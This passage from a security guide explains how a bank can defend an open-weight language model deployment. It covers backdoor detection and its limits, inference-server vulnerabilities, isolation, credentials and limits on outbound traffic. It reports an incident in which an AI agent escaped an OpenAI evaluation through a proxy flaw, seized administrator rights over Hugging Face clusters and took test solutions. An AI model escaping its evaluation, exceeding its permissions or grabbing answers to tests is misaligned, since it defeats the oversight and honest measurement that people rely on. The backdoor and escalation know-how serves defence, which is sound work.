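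The last step measures either how similar the answers to different questions become or how much insecure code the model writes, so someone has to choose a measure that suits the misbehaviour. For the fixed-output backdoor, the test questions were like "What is the capital of France?". A backdoor that acts only on payment requests would probably leave those answers unchanged, so the scanner would pass the model even if it had found the phrase. The bank would need to test with realistic payment requests and count how many the model approves.

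Microsoft says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, may miss other kinds, and should be one of several defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor not to respond to approximate triggers, which would remove the advantage they give the scanner.

### Triggers that are not phrases

A trigger can also be a meaning, a style or a sentence structure. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and texts of 30 tokens, so it was not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner. But people can express the same idea in thousands of ways, so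 there is no single recurring fragment to extract.

Knowing what action a backdoor causes may not be enough to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to work out the meaning that activates a backdoor, given the resulting action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites two further types of backdoor. One splits the trigger into pieces spread over a conversation. In the other, fine-tuning is the trigger, so the bank could scan a downloaded model, find it clean and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning it. This is another reason to check the fine-tuned version too.

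### What "undetectable" means

Better scanners might close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some models can contain backdoors no practical scanner can detect. Their example is also a bank, which pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The firm secretly sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

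A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. An inspector with unlimited computing power might still succeed. The proofs differ in what the inspector may see, which models they cover and what they assume:

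| The inspector sees | Models covered | The proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only answers to queries (black-box) | Any classifier | One-way functions exist: easy to compute, infeasible to reverse |
| All the weights and the training data (white-box) | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by the random Fourier features method | Certain problems about lattices, or regular grids of points, are hard |
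| All the weights and the training data (white-box) | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | Finding a clique planted in a random graph is hard |

The black-box proof uses digital signatures. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a signature on the rest and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can forge a signature or find an input on which the two classifiers differ. But the construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who can read the weights, as the bank can with an open-weight model.

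In the Fourier case, the classifier computes

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) )

where the training method draws the numbers *g*ᵢ at random and learns the weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker trains honestly on honest data and tampers only with the random draw. He picks each *g*ᵢ so that adding a secret key to *x* moves every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the sum was 0.8 (approve), it becomes about −0.8 (refuse), and the reverse works as well. Telling his numbers from truly random ones would mean solving a lattice problem on which modern cryptography relies.

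The white-box proofs do not extend to the bank's language model, which has many layers and which its developer trained by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting all its weights to reduce errors. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave such models as an open question. If the theorem's assumptions hold, no practical scanner can certify every kind of model as free of backdoors.

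Real attackers may never use such constructions. Poisoning the training data is simpler, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a backdoor planted that way would probably be detectable in principle. Scanning is therefore worthwhile, but a clean result deserves limited trust because an attacker can run a published scanner on the model before uploading it. Researchers in TrojAI, for example, developed a training technique that defeats gradient-based trigger inversion.

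### Disrupting a backdoor without finding it

The bank can interfere with a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages a classifier's answers over many copies of an input, each with small random alterations. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than these alterations, it hardly affects the average. Larger alterations protect against larger changes but make the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can also choose a change large enough to affect the average.

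For payment requests, the bank could more simply extract the amount, payee and invoice number, and give the model only those. A trigger phrase in the free text would then never reach the model, although a particular amount could still serve as a trigger.

Further training is a less dependable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Earlier experiments by Anthropic found that ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models and that one form of it made the backdoors harder to detect. The bank therefore cannot rely on its routine fine-tuning to remove one. Specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, and *Dummy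 Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor and using the internal mechanisms it shares with the unknown one to remove both. Reese and colleagues nevertheless consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### What a clean weight scan justifies

As with file scanners, the value of a clean result depends on the attacker. If one in 1,000 models has a fixed-phrase backdoor like those in Microsoft's test, and the scanner misses 12% of them and passes every clean model, a clean result lowers the risk to about one in 8,200. If the backdoors are triggered by meaning instead of a fixed phrase, the risk might stay close to one in 1,000. Nobody knows how many models have backdoors or how common each type is.

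The bank can therefore record that a named scanner, run with stated prompts and measures, found no working trigger in this version of the weights. This result is worth having before a model from an unfamiliar publisher is used in payments. It does not justify letting the model's recommendation release money without a check that works even if the model has a backdoor triggered by a phrase.

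## Hardening the software that serves the model

An outsider could break into the inference server that runs the bank's model even if the model came from an honest publisher, in a safe format and without a backdoor. Hardening means removing ways into that server or restricting them to those who need them.

An inference server typically has five ways in:

| Way in | What legitimately passes through it |
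|---|---|
| Prediction interface | Questions from staff, with any attached files |
| Management interface | Commands to load or remove a model, or to run a job |
| Messages between worker processes | Data exchanged by processes that share one large model |
| Native parsers | Images and video, which fast code in languages such as C turns into numbers |
| Dependencies | Whatever the server passes to libraries that other people wrote |

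Between 2023 and 2026, researchers found serious flaws in all five.

### Interfaces that load models and run jobs

Many of these flaws were dangerous mainly because of the addresses the server listened on. A server that listens on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same machine, while one that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts them from every network the machine belongs to, which may include the internet.

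TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models that Meta and Amazon maintained, lets operators add models through a management interface while it runs. In October 2023 the security firm Oligo Security published a group of flaws in it under the name ShellTorch. The default configuration bound the management interface to 0.0.0.0, which opened it to other machines, and required no password, although according to the documentation it accepted only local connections. The interface also fetched models from any web address, because its list of permitted addresses allowed everything by default (CVE-2023-43654). An outsider could therefore make the server load their own model, which could run code.

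Installing version 0.8.2 was not enough, because it only added a warning about the unrestricted addresses. CSA Singapore's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library*, a government alert, told administrators to configure the management interface correctly and restrict the addresses. Meta changed the default for the management interface in early October.

Ray, a framework for running Python programs across a cluster of machines, has an interface designed to run code that developers submit. Anyone who can reach this interface can use it without authentication (CVE-2023-48022). Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a flaw, because they intend Ray only for strictly controlled networks. Ray's *Security* tells operators to enforce isolation outside the cluster. As of November 2025, no version of Ray had fixed the problem.

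Attackers have exploited Ray since at least late 2023. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a later campaign that used exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency and spread to other clusters. Ray behaved as designed, as its maintainers say, but the design was a poor default for software that so many people connect to the internet.

Ray's developers have since added an optional token, introduced in version 2.52.0. When it is enabled, every machine and client must present this shared secret. In May 2026, Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed "disabled" as the default, but according to newer Ray documentation, the token is enabled by default for every cluster from version 2.61.

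A private address would not have protected every Ray user. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes a flaw that let an attacker reach Ray through a developer's Firefox or Safari browser, which could already connect to Ray. Ray tried to identify browsers by the name they send with each request, but a browser can change that name. The flaw became public in November 2025 and was fixed in version 2.52.0. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws nine months after it became public.

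### The prediction interface

The bank can restrict who uses the prediction interface but cannot close it, because staff need it. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how requests from outside could lead to control of Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. Triton hands models written in Python to a separate process and exchanges data with that process through shared memory, a region that both can read and change. The arrangement is safe only while the region's name stays secret, and two mistakes undermined it:

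- An unusually large request could trigger an error message that included the name.
- Triton lets clients pass data through shared memory of their own, which is faster than sending it over the network. It did not check whether a region that a client named was the client's or Triton's.

An outsider could therefore read and change Triton's internal data. Wiz concluded that this could lead to full control of the server without a password, and withheld the details of the last step. NVIDIA published the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August 2025.

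SecurityWeek lists CVE-2025-23319 and CVE-2025-23320 as high severity and CVE-2025-23334 as medium. A bank that rushed only "critical" patches would have left all three for later, although an attacker could have combined them to take over the server. Ratings also depend on who assigns them. SecurityWeek reported that Oligo Security rated CVE-2023-43654 in TorchServe "critical", while PyTorch's developers rated it "high".

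Some flaws in SGLang, an open-source server for language models, took less ingenuity to exploit. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described one of them, CVE-2026-7302, in its notice *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). The flaw let anyone who could reach the server upload a file anywhere the server process could write, by giving the file a name that pointed outside the intended folder.

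Two other SGLang flaws depended on how the operator had set up API keys, which are passwords for programs. If no key was set, a remote attacker could copy all the model's weights (CVE-2026-15978). If only an administrator key was set, a server information page returned API keys (CVE-2026-15977). SGLang's developers had not yet released a patch for either flaw when CERT/CC described them.

### Messages between worker processes

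A large model may not fit on one graphics processor, so servers split it across several worker processes that exchange messages. Many servers send these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version includes a function that unpickles whatever it receives, so a malicious message can run code just as a malicious model file can.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces this mistake through several inference servers. Oligo first found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code elsewhere. Developers had copied files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang, for example, began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", which is another popular inference server.

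| Project | CVE | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a new engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Made workers check that messages are genuine |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | Left it unpatched |
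| SGLang | None at the time | Fixed it incompletely |

The last two entries describe the situation in November 2025. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the original Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

NVIDIA's fix uses HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret. The receiver repeats the computation and discards any message whose code does not match. This blocks senders who lack the secret, but an attacker who has taken over a worker can use its secret to send malicious pickles. Meta and Modular made a stronger fix by removing pickle from the exchange.

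The vLLM flaw that Oligo Security lists as fixed is fixed only in the new engine. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, vLLM's developers decided not to repair the old engine because the change would be "fairly invasive". The old engine has been off by default since version 0.8.0, and the flaw affects only deployments that split a model across several machines. Anyone who still runs the old engine that way has to rely on a secure network. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) adds that the main machine in a multi-machine vLLM deployment opened a message channel on every network it belonged to, even when the deployment did not use that channel.

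The mistake occurred repeatedly in SGLang. In March 2026 CERT/CC published CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, which describe two optional parts of the server that unpickled messages from anyone who could connect. Orca Security had found both, and version 0.5.10 fixed them. In May CERT/CC published CVE-2026-7301, which describes the same mistake in another part of the server that listened on 0.0.0.0 by default. SGLang's maintainers had not responded, and there was no patch.

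### Parsers and other people's libraries

A multimodal model accepts images or video as well as text, so its server has to decode them. In February 2026 vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw in this step, CVE-2026-22778, which combined two faults. The first was in a JPEG 2000 decoder, part of the libraries vLLM uses, which could write beyond the memory set aside for it. An attacker could use such an overflow to run code, but would normally have to guess where the program's data was in memory, because operating systems randomize its location.

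The second fault made guessing easy because vLLM responded to invalid images with an error message containing a memory address. *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that this reduced the number of possible positions from four billion to about eight.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that a default installation of vLLM has no authentication, and that the attack was feasible even with an API key enabled. The flaw affects versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it. Only servers for models that accept video are exposed, so the bank's text assistant would not have been affected, but a model that read scanned payment forms would need the same kind of decoder as those video models.

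One of the ShellTorch flaws was in SnakeYAML, a library TorchServe used to read YAML configuration files. Versions of SnakeYAML before 2.0 can build harmful objects from a hostile file. The flaw's identifier, CVE-2022-1471, dates from the year before Oligo Security's report, so a scan of TorchServe's dependencies could have found it. Such a scan would probably miss ShadowMQ's copied files, because an inventory of installed packages does not show that part of SGLang came from vLLM.

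### How many servers are exposed

Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine, accepts only local connections by default. Briefly's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* notes that changing just the address it listens on exposes it to the internet. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 hosts exposed this way.

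The 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts are the total found over 293 days of scanning, not the number exposed at any one time. About 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. Nearly half of the total advertised tool calling, which lets a model ask to run a program or get data from another system. The scan recorded the capabilities each host advertised, and a model that can ask for a tool does not necessarily have one connected, so the scan does not confirm reports that these hosts could execute code.

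The counts for other software are rougher. Lumelsky and Elbaz give the number of exposed Ray servers as both "over 200,000" and "more than 230,000", and say that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet in 2025, and tens of thousands of addresses with TorchServe in 2023. These figures show that many operators skip the network isolation that the developers of Ray and vLLM rely on, but they are not counts of victims, because a reachable server may be patched or password-protected.

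### A procedure for the bank's server

The bank's engineers can harden their server in nine steps:

1. Require authentication on every interface, including those for metrics and server information. This would have stopped strangers from loading models into TorchServe, submitting jobs to Ray or copying weights from SGLang. The check should take place in a reverse proxy, a program in front of the server that forwards only approved requests. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* recommends this arrangement for OpenVINO's own model server. A proxy would also have kept anyone without a login away from vLLM's video decoder, which vLLM's API key did not.

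2. Separate management from prediction. Advisers' computers should be able to send questions but not commands to load a model. This would have prevented outsiders from using TorchServe's management interface. It would probably have broken the Triton chain too, if the proxy had forwarded only predictions and refused requests to register shared memory.

3. Make every interface listen on a private address, then test from outside that nothing answers. TorchServe's documentation described a safe default that the software did not have, so reading the manual is not enough. This step would have kept the Ollama hosts and SGLang's message channel (CVE-2026-7301) off the internet. It would not have stopped the browser attack on Ray.

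4. Encrypt and authenticate traffic between workers, and give them a network of their own. This would have kept outsiders from sending the malicious messages in ShadowMQ. vLLM's *Security* states that communication between machines is insecure by default and requires an isolated network. Authentication without encryption leaves a gap in Ray, where anyone who can read unencrypted traffic can copy the token, which never expires.

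5. Let the server load models only from the bank's registry. This would have blocked CVE-2023-43654 in TorchServe. The engineers should also restrict the web addresses from which the server fetches images and video, since the attack on vLLM could start with a link to a hostile video.

6. Remove unused features. The three SGLang flaws in worker messages all required optional functions for generating images or splitting up the work, as did the upload flaw. A further one, CVE-2026-7304, arose only if the operator let clients supply their own code for adjusting the model's choice of words. A text assistant needs none of these. Triton's Python component is harder to remove, because components for other kinds of model also depend on it.

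7. Run the server without root rights, the unlimited permissions of an administrator, and let it write only to a temporary folder. An attacker who used CVE-2026-7302 could then have changed only temporary files. This step limits damage and does not keep anyone out. An attacker who can run code on the server can still read the weights and customers' data, because the server itself has to read them.

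8. Limit the size and rate of requests, and replace detailed error messages with a general one. A size limit might have prevented the leak in Triton, and general messages would have hidden both Triton's secret name and vLLM's memory address. A rate limit alone does little once an address has leaked. At one attempt a minute, an attacker could try eight positions in eight minutes, whereas four billion would take more than 12 years even at ten attempts a second.

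9. Patch by a deadline, for example within seven days for a flaw that outsiders can reach and within 30 for any other. Even 30 days would have closed the browser flaw in Ray almost eight months before CISA listed it as exploited. If there is no patch, the engineers should switch off or isolate the affected feature by the same date.

The last rule matters because patches can take months. CERT/CC told SGLang's maintainers about the upload flaw on 2 April 2026, and Kodem Security's *CVE-2026-7302* still listed no fixed version in July.

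### How official guidance compares

The US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with six other agencies from the United States and allied countries. The guidance is intended for owners of national security systems and defence companies that deploy AI systems built by others (NSA, 2024). A bank that deploys an open-weight model is in much the same technical position. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Launches Guidance for Secure AI Deployment*, the advice follows the life of a system, from securing the environment, to protecting the system continuously, to operating and maintaining it securely.

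Its advice on hardening overlaps with the nine steps but is more general. It recommends running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, monitoring the network, configuring firewalls with allowlists and applying patches, including those from GPU makers. A firewall admitting only the bank's own computers would have kept internet attackers away from nearly every flaw described here. That firewall alone would not have distinguished an adviser who asks questions from an engineer who loads models, so the bank still has to work out which interfaces its server has and who needs each one.

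The guidance also recommends Zero Trust, the principle that a connection should not be trusted just because it comes from inside the organisation's network. Ray and vLLM instead trust connections from inside the network and rely on it for protection. The browser attack on Ray supports the NSA's recommendation, because the hostile requests came from a developer's own machine. The bank should isolate the workers' network, as vLLM's developers ask, but still authenticate the traffic inside it.

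### Unknown flaws, and the cost of hardening

Most of the nine steps protect against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. An engineer who had closed TorchServe's management interface in 2022 would have been safe from ShellTorch without knowing about it. The steps help much less against someone with legitimate access. Malware on an adviser's laptop, for example, could use her login to send requests that exploit an unknown flaw in the prediction interface.

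The bank cannot patch a flaw until the vendor releases a fix. Wiz reported the Triton flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released its fix 81 days later. Wiz published its explanation of the flaws the same day, so attackers could start using it as soon as the bank could start patching.

Fixing a flaw in vLLM does not fix it in a project that copied the faulty file, and that project may have no CVE of its own for the bank's tools to find. When a flaw is found in one inference server, the bank's engineers should therefore check whether their own server contains the same code, even if nobody has announced a problem with it.

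Hardening can also slow the server. Triton's shared-memory feature avoids copying large amounts of data over the network, so switching it off brings that copying back. The bank would hardly notice the delay with short text questions, but might with large scanned documents.

Hardening can cause compatibility problems that are more serious than a loss of speed. Once a Ray cluster requires the authentication token, it rejects every machine and client that lacks it. Monitoring tools that collect Ray's metrics need the token too. An engineer who upgrades without distributing the token could stop the service, and may be tempted to restore it by turning authentication off again. She should first test the upgrade on a separate server, with every program that connects to the production server, early enough to meet the patch deadline.

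## Isolation, credentials and outbound traffic: limiting the damage

A hardened server can still contain an undiscovered flaw, and a scanner can miss a malicious file. The bank's engineers should therefore assume that an attacker's code is already running on the machine that loads new models or on the inference server, and work out what it could do. It could attack other programs on the same machine, use any credentials it finds there (passwords, keys and tokens), and open connections to other machines.

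### What hostile code shares with its host

Isolation reduces what hostile code shares with its host, the machine it runs on. Programs on one machine normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles their system calls and controls memory, files, devices and network connections.

| Layer | What the code shares with the host | What an attacker needs to get out |
|---|---|---|
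| Ordinary process | The kernel, and every file its user account can open | Often nothing, because the account's files are already within reach |
| Container | The kernel | A flaw in the kernel or the container software, or a container with excessive permissions |
| User-space kernel | The kernel, but only through an intermediary program | Usually a flaw in the intermediary and another in the host |
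| Micro virtual machine | The processor and a small program that manages virtual machines | A flaw in that program or in the processor |
| Separate machine | Only the network | A flaw or a credential that works on another machine |

If the data scientist loads a hostile pickle on her laptop as an ordinary process, its code can read her documents and saved passwords. Inside a container, the code could read only the container's files, but its system calls would still go to the host's kernel, which is large enough to contain undiscovered flaws.

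Google's gVisor is a user-space kernel that handles most of a container's system calls itself and passes only a limited set to the host. This slows down programs that make many system calls. A micro virtual machine, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, has its own kernel and very few virtual devices. It starts in a fraction of a second, so the bank can create one for each untrusted file and destroy it afterwards.

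Scanning a model and converting it from pickle to safetensors do not need a graphics processor (GPU), so the bank can do its riskiest loading in a micro virtual machine or on a separate machine.

### Why GPUs weaken isolation

The inference server is harder to isolate because a large model needs a GPU to answer quickly. Programs use the GPU through a driver, part of which runs with the kernel's full privileges. A container with GPU access can therefore reach privileged code that other containers cannot. gVisor helps less because it forwards permitted GPU requests to the host's driver. A virtual machine can have a whole GPU and its own copy of the driver, so a flaw in the driver endangers mainly that virtual machine, but the bank then can't share the GPU with other work as easily.

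The software that connects containers to GPUs can also have flaws. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes one in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, which INCIBE lists with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. Whenever a container with GPU access started, the toolkit ran a helper program with administrator rights on the host. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files it starts from. Whoever built the image could use those settings to make the helper run their own code and so gain control of the host.

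An attacker therefore had to choose or alter the image. A malicious pickle in a container that had already started could not exploit the flaw directly, but might have if it could also start new containers. Wiz advises prioritizing patches for hosts that run images from public or untrusted sources, even if those hosts can't be reached from the internet.

The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixed it. NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days after receiving the report, and Wiz published an explanation of the flaw two days later. CISA's assessment in the MITRE record lists no exploitation, but it dates from the day after Wiz's article, so it is weak evidence of what attackers did later.

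Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, the year before. It too let an attacker take over the host.

Such flaws are most dangerous at hosting services, where containers from different customers share a machine. A customer who escapes from a container could read or alter other customers' models and data. Wiz reports that its researchers demonstrated similar escapes at Replicate and DigitalOcean and reached sensitive customer data.

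Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. If the bank rents GPUs, it should ask the provider whether the bank's containers share a kernel with other customers' containers.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent that had left an OpenAI security evaluation started with a single uploaded dataset and gained administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's internal clusters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the agent's speed and autonomy as new, but not its methods, so the weaknesses it exploited matter just as much when the attacker is human.

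Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to the service that processes datasets. Anyone can upload a dataset, so this service constantly handles untrusted content. It ran in Hugging Face's production cluster, a group of machines on which the program Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods.

Hugging Face first described two ways of running code through a malicious dataset. Its later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gives more detail. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), only the second weakness let the intruder run code. The first let the intruder read local files, which was enough to expose the secrets and tokens in the pod's environment.

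Two accounts of the later report, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* and trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), describe what failed next:

| What failed | What the intruder gained |
|---|---|
| Pods could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a machine its own credentials | The identity of the machine under the pod |
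| The cluster allowed the intruder to create a privileged pod with access to the host's files | Administrator rights on that machine, and a presence on eleven machines |
| One stored secret held 136 keys | A key to the company's private network and a credential for a connector that several clusters shared |
| The connector's account belonged to a group with unlimited rights | Control of two clusters within one second |
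| The key for signing identity tokens was among the cluster's secrets | The ability to create valid tokens |
| A GitHub application had broad permissions | Write access to source code |

The intruder didn't need a flaw like CVE-2025-23266 to escape its container, because it had permission to create a privileged container. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* counts twelve steps in the escalation. In ten, the intruder read something, mostly existing credentials, and in the other two it created tokens from material it had already read. Delinea sells identity security, so it has an interest in this interpretation, but noze also concludes that the intruder moved between systems using identities instead of exploits.

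Hugging Face recovered actions dating from 9 to 13 July, including the intruder's preparations elsewhere. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July. At 19:53 UTC the intruder created the privileged pod, and by 22:43 it had administrator rights across clusters.

Hugging Face credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The later report qualifies this success. According to noze, several monitoring tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time or gave them high enough priority. The last recorded action came on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access.

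The intruder opened five datasets, which held solutions to security tests, and read some operational records about searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and no unauthorised changes to source code. Its published packages matched their recorded hashes. Hugging Face believes the intruder wanted the test solutions, so the small loss is weak evidence that its defences would have contained an intruder with other aims.

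Hugging Face closed both entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the rules for starting pods and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked access to the metadata service from every pod in the cluster only after the incident. Researchers at Wiz had shown in 2024 that a hostile model in Hugging Face's hosted inference service could use the metadata service to take on a machine's identity, and had recommended blocking access to the metadata service.

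The bank's engineers should check their own cluster for the same weaknesses by listing every account with unlimited rights, testing whether the metadata service responds to requests from inside a pod, and searching the stored secrets for signing keys. They should also set an alert for any conversion job that reads credentials or contacts an unfamiliar address. These jobs have almost no legitimate reason to do either, so false alarms should be rare. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, matches alerts to each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion.

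### Removing credentials and shortening their lives

The bank's conversion machine opens unfamiliar pickles, so it is safest without any credentials, and it doesn't need them. Another program can put the download on a disk to which the conversion machine has read-only access, and later collect the converted file. Hostile code would then find no password or token to steal.

The inference server needs a credential to fetch models from the registry. The credential should let it read only the models it serves, and not change them. The server can request a token when it needs one, and the issuing service can make the token expire after 15 minutes. A stolen token would then work for at most 15 minutes, whereas a stolen permanent key would keep working.

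A short token lifetime helps less while the attacker still controls the server, because the hostile code can request another token. But each request leaves a record, and the attacker loses access once the engineers isolate the server and the last token expires. At Hugging Face, the attacker controlled several clusters less than three hours after the privileged pod was created. A one-day token would probably have remained valid throughout.

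Short-lived tokens offer no protection if an attacker has the signing key, because he can make new ones. The bank should keep that key in a separate service or a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens without releasing the key. The engineers also need to be able to replace the key quickly, because replacing individual tokens would not stop an attacker who had copied the key.

SANS Internet Storm Center likewise recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the identities that programs use.

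### Dividing the network

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks every connection between them that the engineers have not approved. For the bank, the rules might be:

| Machine | Connections it may open | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Download machine | To the model hub | A hub token that can only read, if the model requires one |
| Conversion machine | None | None |
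| Inference server | To the registry | A 15-minute token for approved models |
| Reverse proxy | To the inference server's prediction interface and the staff login service | A certificate that identifies the proxy |

Hostile code on the inference server could still attack the registry through the permitted connection, so the registry needs hardening too. But the code could not connect to the customer database. When an adviser attaches a customer file, the proxy can send that file to the model without giving the server a route to the others.

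A credential can undo this separation. One of the keys at Hugging Face let the intruder join a compromised machine to the company's private network, which put other internal systems within reach. The bank should keep such keys off machines that process untrusted files and require separate approval before a new machine can join the network.

### Controlling what leaves

Egress control applies the same principle to outbound traffic. The firewall blocks all destinations by default and allows only those the server needs. The bank's inference server does not need access to any internet address. The engineers should also prevent the server from looking up arbitrary internet names, because a lookup can carry data out in the name itself.

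Blocking known malicious sites is much weaker. The intruder at Hugging Face received commands and sent data through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. As noze points out, these would not trigger an alarm based on a site's reputation. The malicious models that JFrog found also sent credentials out through the hub.

The approved route can itself have flaws. According to the summary on Schneier on Security, one of the main routes to the internet from OpenAI's evaluation environment was a proxy for downloading software packages. The agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that proxy. The bank should patch its own proxies as urgently as any server that outsiders can reach, and keep them in a separate zone.

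#### How long it takes to steal a model

A limit on speed can help even when the attacker has found a way out. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. There are eight bits in a byte, so the thief has to send 1.12 trillion bits:

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

At 1 gigabit per second, this takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 1.12 million seconds, or about 13 days. The smaller the data, the less the limit helps:

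| What the attacker sends | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| The weights compressed to four bits each | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3.2 days |
| 200 MB of weights added by fine-tuning | 200 MB | 1.6 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 10,000 customer files of 10 KB each | 100 MB | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| An access token | 1 KB | Under a second | Under a second |

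Compression makes a stolen model slightly less accurate, but a thief may accept that to save ten days. The fine-tuning row matters most to the bank. Many fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a small set of new ones, and because the original model is public, a thief needs only the new weights. A speed limit on outbound traffic therefore protects a developer's secret 140 GB model far better than it protects the bank's fine-tuning or its customers' files.

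The limit also has to apply to the servers' combined outbound traffic. If 20 servers hold the same model and each may send 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controls them all can copy a different part of the model from each and have all of it in under 16 hours.

A delay is useful only if somebody notices the transfer before it ends. The recorded activity in the Hugging Face case lasted about four and a half days. In that time, a thief sending 1 megabit per second would get about 48 gigabytes, which is roughly a third of the full model or all of the compressed version. The bank should also set an alert on the total volume that each server sends in a day. A thief sending at that rate would transfer 10.8 gigabytes a day, which would stand out on a server that sends only text.

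Sending text takes little bandwidth. If a model writes 50 tokens a second for each adviser, at about four bytes a token, each answer uses about 1.6 kilobits per second. A hundred simultaneous answers would need about 160 kilobits per second, or somewhat more with formatting and encryption. A limit of 1 megabit per second would leave room for normal work, but it might be too low for a model that produces images.

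Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it was limiting outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold its model weights. As in this calculation, it reasoned that the weights are so large that a low limit could give staff time to detect a theft, even after an attacker has broken into much of the system. Anthropic described these first controls as preliminary. The announcement was a company statement, not an independent test.

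*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, includes bandwidth limits in a wider set of defences. It identifies 38 ways of stealing weights, and recommends keeping copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to the weights. A bandwidth limit does not stop an employee from copying the weights to a disk, so the bank also has to control backups, removable storage and physical access.

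### Confidential computing

The layers described so far protect the host from hostile code but do not protect the bank's model from the host. If the bank rents a machine, an administrator at the cloud provider or an attacker who has taken over the host may be able to read the weights and customer data from memory. RAND's report recommends confidential computing, which is meant to prevent this.

A processor with this feature encrypts the memory of a virtual machine with a key that the host's software cannot read. To know that the protection is active, the bank uses attestation, a signed report from the hardware:

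1. The bank stores its model in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key in its own key service.
2. The virtual machine starts on the rented hardware, and the processor computes hashes of the software it has loaded.
3. The processor signs those hashes with a key that its manufacturer can vouch for. The GPU signs a similar report.
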